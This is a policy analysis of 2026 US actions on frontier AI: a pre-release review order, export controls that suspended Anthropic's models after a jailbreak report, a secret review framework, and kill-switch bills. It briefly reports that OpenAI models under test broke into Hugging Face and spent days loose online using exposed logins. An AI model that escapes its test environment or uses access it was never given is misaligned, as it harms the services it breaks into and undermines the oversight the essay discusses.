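| 2 June | President Trump told agencies to design a review of frontier models | The president's authority over agencies | No |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Export controls | Yes |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted selected organisations using Mythos 5 | Export controls | Yes, outside the exemption |
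| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few partners only | A government request | Not formally |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models | Export controls, with a right to reimpose them | Anthropic made commitments in return |
| 8 July | Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Informal approval | Not formally |
| By 1 August | Officials finished the review framework | The order of 2 June | Officially no, but the text is secret |

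### The voluntary review

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security in May, but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several technology executives had objected, and that Trump told reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it". Officials won the industry over partly by cutting the review period from 90 days to 30, according to press reports cited in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

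The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the review. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser, had pushed for an order without licensing because he thought licensing would favour the biggest companies, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

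The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, and Just Security points out that the public might never get it. The vague text could be used that way, but the order does not require it.

Other parts of the order were less disputed. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate fixes for software flaws. It also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack, under laws that include the one used against Robert Morris in 1990.

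### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

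On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source close to Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Fortune (2026) also reports a 90-minute deadline. The two sides dispute whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was hard to reach.

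At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). The requirement applied "until further notice". By about 10 p.m., nobody could use Fable.

### Why every user lost access

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad. A website can block most visitors from another country by checking where they connect from, but that check can't distinguish a French student in Boston from her American classmates. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order also took effect immediately and applied to the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic shut out everyone.

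Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew export controls would make the models unavailable in the US and wanted that result. The administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before it turned to export controls, which supports that view. If the article is right, officials used a power over foreign trade to take a product away from Americans.

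A company that already checked its customers' identities, as banks must, might have been able to cut off only some of them. The episode gives AI developers a commercial reason to start such checks, although the order did not require them. Anthropic had already introduced its own surveillance control, keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy had "real costs for us with customers".

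### The return of Fable and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day, almost three weeks after it disappeared.

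In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity to officials (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to a letter quoted by the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The government gave up an access control but gained a promise of reports about how people misuse the models. How intrusive these reports are depends on how much they reveal about individual customers.

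The company also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, faced the same concerns but received no order. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. Officials approved a broad release twelve days later, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

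### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both grounds depend on Anthropic having exported something.

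Under export law, an American company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers set during training. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred.

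The department's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply weak because the rules exclude the version of a program that computers run from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that a model's individual answers might count as technology if someone needed them to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no such items.

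Congress already had a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked the power. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already have. Officials acted in June 2026 without a new law, unlike in 2001, when they got an existing draft passed.

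A court may never rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it, and Commerce lifted it a week later. The government could argue that there is nothing left to decide. It made the same argument after taking Yonas Fikre off the no-fly list, and the Supreme Court rejected it because officials had not ruled out listing him again. Lutnick explicitly reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which should make the argument harder to win here too.

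### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials had a sensible reason for wanting a delay, since a few weeks' head start helps defenders if a model finds flaws faster than agencies can repair them. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously. The article says officials had warned the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. It also says the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

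Anthropic denies that last point. It tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them too. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

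Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the report could check. Lutnick's letter did not describe the flaw. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response was out of proportion. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

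The public evidence on this jailbreak favours Anthropic. The company's position on jailbreaks in general is weaker, because it predicted in its 12 June statement that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A government could reasonably want to prepare for that before hundreds of millions of people have the model. But it had the same reason to prepare on 9 June, when, by the company's account, officials let the release go ahead.

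As of 12 June, Anthropic had heard of no jailbreak of Fable that had led to harm. The harm from the order was more certain, because customers lost a product they were using and defenders lost a tool for finding flaws. The order also worried allies. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to depend less on American AI.

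### Arbitrariness and retaliation

Some critics suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the June order was about safety or about crushing a company the administration disliked.

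Officials' remarks don't fully dispel the suspicion. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the order partly to personality clashes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A regulator may fairly consider whether a company will fix a flaw quickly, but that is very different from judging a model by how well the company's executives get on with officials.

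There is also evidence against retaliation. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back its model too. The Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of a long history of targeting its enemies, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and another administration might have done something similar. The most likely explanation seems to be that officials were really alarmed and bad relations made it worse.

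The charge that Commerce acted arbitrarily is easier to support. Trump had given agencies until 1 August to develop a test for dangerous models, and Commerce acted ten days into that period. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not meet the standard set by Mythos, but nobody had published a standard. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and called the approvals "almost vibes-based", in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

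### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had met the August deadline but would not disclose what its AI framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

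The government released 132 pages in September. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a critic of the secrecy, found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few essential documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. One was a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

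Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Attackers could use a published hacking test to learn which abilities to look for, and developers could use it to train their models to score below the threshold. But Protect Democracy also asked which organisations were trusted partners and what law authorised the framework, and disclosing the legal basis seems much less likely to help an attacker. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

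The federal privacy board raised a similar objection to the secret interpretation of Section 215, saying that people could not know what the law was. The comparison is imperfect because Section 215 orders were compulsory, while the framework is officially voluntary.

### Is it a licensing system?

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company breaks the law if it acts without permission. Anthropic was in that position for 18 days in June, at least for its foreign users. No public rule requires other developers to get permission, and the executive order expressly disclaims any such requirement.

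Critics on both left and right think the distinction hardly matters. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together create a licensing system, though no single one does, because the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. (Adam Conner wrote both that article and the one in Lawfare, so they count as one opinion.) *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

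OpenAI's cooperation is weaker evidence of government pressure than its timing suggests. It came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a rival, but OpenAI may have been willing anyway. Earlier that month, one of its executives had told Politico that the company would push for compulsory evaluations of advanced models. OpenAI also described the limited release as a short-term step. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a developer openly declining the review and releasing a frontier model without punishment.

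The executive order may also have made it easier to introduce compulsory licensing later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a workable licensing law would need a government test to show when a model has become dangerous, and the order creates one.

Several critics of the June order wanted the government to have more formal power over AI. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer accepts that licensing may be necessary but calls this version the worst kind, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

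### The Hugging Face incident and the bills in Congress

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike the June alarm, this was an actual intrusion. It happened after the executive order and the export controls, so it cannot have caused either. It also exposed a gap in both measures, because they mainly concern who gets a model on release, and these models were still being tested.

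Members of Congress proposed several AI bills. The AI Kill Switch Act covers the power to order a shutdown. The Stop Rogue AI Act covers identifying and monitoring AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Monitoring an agent can also reveal what its user is doing, so the bill could put people as well as software under surveillance. The Center for American Progress describes the AI Kill Switch Act and a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems it identified. In September, opponents in the Senate blocked a shutdown bill. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

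Any shutdown law has to settle who can give the order, on what grounds, for how long and with what penalties. Officials settled these questions for the June order without a law written for the purpose. A single cabinet secretary signed it, citing a risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. The order had no end date and didn't need a judge's approval. Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed, and the public learned the terms from a leaked letter.

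The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would give presidents a clearer power than they have now, which a president could abuse. It would also do little to restrain officials who could still send another export-control letter, so the think tank proposes applying the same limits whatever legal authority an administration uses.

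## What the record predicts after a serious AI incident

No one was known to have been harmed when the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. An AI system that killed people would put far more pressure on officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced that July, uses ten deaths or $100 million in damage as one of its triggers, which is a reasonable threshold for a serious incident. Past shocks can't show how likely such an incident is, but they suggest that officials would start with measures that had already been drafted. Several such measures exist for AI.

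### Customer identification for computing power

The oldest of these drafts would give cloud computing companies a duty that banks have had since 2003. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump told the Commerce Department to make companies that rent out computing power verify their foreign customers and keep records on them. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from attacking through rented American servers. He acted under a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks (Hayes, Tremaine et al., 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*).

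President Biden's 2023 order on AI extended the customer identification idea to AI training. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes how Commerce combined this order with the earlier one in a proposed rule in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to identify foreign customers and report any who were training large AI models that could help hackers. The text of the rule, reproduced by Justia (2024), calls the identification requirement a "Customer Identification Program", the same name used for banks. An emergency declared over hacking thus became part of the legal basis for a proposal to monitor AI developers, without a new vote in Congress.

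The proposal then stalled. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule would be ineffective. A hacker could presumably use a stolen identity or rent servers from a foreign company. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. That March, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and Commerce does not appear to have finished it since.

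The US has introduced some customer checks through export licences for chips. A rule published in the Federal Register in January (2026) allows some chip sales to China only if the recipient screens its remote users. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration has imposed similar checks case by case, although it had abandoned the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required them generally.

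Commerce went further on 19 November 2026 with a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or that have a parent company there. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. To comply, a data centre has to find out who owns its larger customers. The rule took effect immediately and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that it narrows Commerce's long-standing view that remote use is not an export.

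The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a gap in existing chip controls, and no sudden attack prompted it. The November rule also removed a 2025 control on exporting model weights. In March, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

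### Licences and incident reports for models

Identity checks for people who use powerful models are less developed, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that this is why the June order shut out everyone. Officials planning another such order would have reason to want those checks in place first. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a more drastic proposal in 2024 for AI chips that would stop working without a valid operating licence (Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026)).

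Proposals to license models come partly from the industry. Two days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI systems doing AI research, which could speed up the other dangers. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed.

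The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security, far longer than the 24 hours pipeline operators get. The FRONTIER Act also covers incident reporting, along with outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that its sponsors have been reconsidering how far it should override state laws.

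The kill switch bill is another example of a draft that was ready before the event. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the text is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Trump had said in April that there should be a kill switch (Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026)). In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement, but the governor vetoed it.

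### Six predictions

The predictions below are for the United States, and each applies only if the government adopts the kind of measure described. The percentages are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Historical basis | Confidence | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first binding measure will use a power the executive already has | The pipeline order of 2021; the export order of June 2026 | 85% | Congress passes a new control before any agency issues a binding order |
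| Any major law passed within a year will include an older proposal that would not have prevented the incident | Secret searches in the PATRIOT Act | 80% | An independent inquiry finds that every main power addresses a cause of the incident |
| Orders suspending a model will end within a year, and new identity checks will still apply after five | The six-week ban on liquids; customer checks at banks | 70% | A suspension lasts longer than a year, or the checks end within five |
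| Officials or legislators will extend any temporary power at least once | The PATRIOT Act, Section 702, the pipeline orders, and British and French emergency laws | 85% | The power ends on its first expiry date, with no replacement |
| Agencies will use data collected for AI safety for another purpose within ten years | Section 702 and drug trafficking; the terrorist watchlist | 65% | Auditors with full access find no such use |
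| Within two years developers will get the rules changed, while users who lose access will have no independent appeal | The rewritten pipeline order; the no-fly list | 70% | Users get an independent appeal, or developers get no significant change |

The prediction about existing powers is fairly safe, because an agency can issue an order much faster than Congress can pass a law. The prediction about older proposals is more useful as a warning. After 9/11, officials who had long wanted to remove Saddam Hussein could argue much more easily for invading Iraq, which had no part in the attacks. An AI incident could similarly help people promote plans that have little to do with it, such as banning open models or cutting off China.

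Identity checks will probably outlast model suspensions because they annoy people less. Customers who lose a model keep complaining until it comes back, but those who have uploaded a passport once have little reason to. This prediction could easily be wrong, since Britain scrapped its identity cards and the cloud proposal has not advanced in almost three years.

Reuse is the hardest prediction to test, since agencies may do it in secret. They would be strongly tempted to search logs of conversations with an AI model, which may include a person's medical worries, legal problems and political opinions, whereas a phone record shows whom someone called. How much they could search would depend largely on how long companies have to keep the logs. Anthropic's 30-day limit for Fable would leave investigators much less than a five-year period, which is how long banks keep identity records.

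The record is a poor guide to whether Congress would act. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in 45 days, took ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack to require incident reports, and passed no encryption law after San Bernardino. The number of deaths probably matters, as does whether the government agrees on a draft. Most of the cases behind these predictions are well known because controls followed, so the percentages may be too high.

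### Where the comparison with terrorism breaks down

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so the government could inspect those companies, much as it inspects about 100 pipeline operators, without collecting information about millions of people. This makes a narrow and fairly unintrusive control more feasible for AI than it was for terrorism. Having so few companies also means that a single order can take a product away from everyone, as the June order did.

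Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no order can recall the copies. A suspension would then stop only the versions that companies run on their own servers. To go further, officials would have to control chips, watch data centres or search for people running the model, which would start to look much more like the surveillance that followed 9/11. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though better rules at home could still help.

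The danger may also grow as models improve. If it does, a control still in force in 2040 may be a sensible response to a lasting problem. Steamboat regulation is a better precedent for this than counterterrorism law. Congress passed a vague inspection law in 1838 after a series of boiler explosions, tightened it in 1852 when people kept dying, and created a national inspection service in 1871. The Coast Guard still inspects vessels today, and few people consider this an abuse of emergency powers.

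The danger from a particular model usually shrinks as rivals catch up and defenders fix the flaws it can find, and within a year or two the model is no longer exceptional. That seems a good reason to keep any order against a named model short-lived, though testing of whatever models are most capable at the time could reasonably be permanent.

### Overreach or inaction

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be. The June order had all three. The first would apply much less to a similar order issued after a deadly incident, because harm would already have occurred, but the order could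 still restrict people who weren't responsible and bypass normal lawmaking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, than restrict AI models. People dealt with internet worms by fixing software faster and paying researchers to report flaws, without restricting who could own a computer. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think that restricting models gains a few months at most, because freely available ones soon catch up, and that governments would need increasingly intrusive powers to keep enforcing the restrictions. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

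That is a fair demand, but WannaCry and the Colonial Pipeline attack suggest that companies may not become more resilient without binding rules. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is also mainly about people misusing AI, so it is less useful against a system that its own developer fails to contain, as happened in July.

The legal scholars Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier worry more about legislation than about executive orders. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), they argue that hasty laws tend to stay because businesses adapt to the rules and come to depend on them. They would leave most problems to ordinary lawsuits over negligence and defective products. If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier recommend an expiry date, a required review of the results, and a "sunrise clause", which delays a law until the agency can enforce it.

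A sunrise clause would suit the AI Kill Switch Act because the bill gives the cybersecurity agency CISA 90 days to write the bill's main rule, and CISA has spent more than four years on its last incident-reporting rule. But the clause could leave the country with no rule for years. Lawsuits mostly compensate victims after the event, which helps little if the event is very large.

Others want Congress to write the emergency power before anyone needs it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the June order had a plausible legal basis but calls on Congress to set "meaningful standards and a defined process". He quotes Amodei's request for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Acting in advance would give legislators more time to think than they had in October 2001. But France already had its emergency law in 2015, and the early vote it required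 did not stop parliament from repeatedly extending the emergency.

For supporters of a shutdown law, inaction is the greater danger. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's models spent four days loose on the internet in July and used exposed logins to get into at least four online services. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. Yet Lieu's bill was still in committee at the end of November.

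Congress's inaction after July is good evidence that not every AI alarm leads to overreach. It doesn't show that the bill was a good one, and critics think a shutdown could itself do great harm, a case made most bluntly in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). But inaction could also make later overreach more likely. If the next incident kills people and Congress has passed nothing, officials will probably stretch an existing power again.

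### How to design a temporary power to suspend a model

The AI Kill Switch Act is a useful test because its text is public. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a company to restrict or shut down a model. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

| Safeguard | In the bill | Past case where it helped | Past case where it failed |
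| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific trigger | Partly | The USA FREEDOM Act required a specific search term | Section 215 required only "relevant" records |
| Time limit | No | France's twelve-day limit forced a vote | The pipeline orders' 90-day limit ended none of them |
| Publication | Partly | Exposure of the phone records programme led to reform | The surveillance court's 2026 ruling stayed secret past its legal deadline |
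| Court review | Yes | *ACLU v. Clapper*, with both sides present | Secret hearings with only government lawyers |
| Ban on reuse | No | Britain destroyed its identity register | Congress added drugs to Section 702 |

#### Trigger

The bill's trigger is too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Read literally, this excludes unreleased models and perhaps all new ones, unless officials treat a company's successive models as a single technology.

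A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, so a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files might qualify. Officials could stretch this definition, as they did a vague word in Section 215 when nobody was there to argue against them. A better trigger would require evidence of serious harm, or of a specific and imminent risk of it, whether or not the incident began in a test.

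#### Time limit

Deadlines have worked badly when the executive could extend its own orders, as it did with the pipeline orders. An order against a model could end after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it, and after 90 days unless Congress did. It should also end if the law behind it expires, unlike Section 702 collection. If the model were still dangerous after three months, the government would have a strong case to put to legislators.

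#### Publication

The bill requires the secretary to report each order to Congress, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require the secretary to tell the public. The company has to notify users, so the order would be hard to keep secret, but the reasons for it could stay hidden. Officials have good grounds to withhold details of a flaw that attackers could use, but those grounds rarely justify withholding an order's legal basis. Since officials can apparently miss a publication deadline without penalty, the safest rule would automatically cancel an order if they didn't publish its legal basis within a few days.

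#### Court review

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, which would stay in force unless the court suspended it. This is a sensible answer to Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's worry that judges act too slowly in an emergency, because officials can act first and defend the decision afterwards. But the court has no deadline, and the government could withdraw an order before the court ruled, as it took Yonas Fikre off the no-fly list. The law should let the case continue even after the order is withdrawn.

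Only the company can use these procedures. The bill would also require developers to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the product's terms of service, and an emergency order could include such suspensions. As in the Lori Drew prosecution, a company's own terms would carry legal force. Users could lose access to a tool they need for work over a breach that hasn't happened yet, and the bill gives them no right of appeal. Congress could fix this by removing the reference to terms of service and giving users a hearing.

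#### Ban on reuse

After an order, a company must preserve the model's weights and "telemetry", meaning records of how the system has been running, which may include what people asked it. The department can inspect these records or subpoena them. The bill exempts what companies hand over from freedom of information laws but doesn't limit how agencies may use it. Congress could copy the limits it set for cyber incident reports in 2022. Deleting users' records once the investigation ends would protect users better, because a later Congress can't authorise a search of deleted data.
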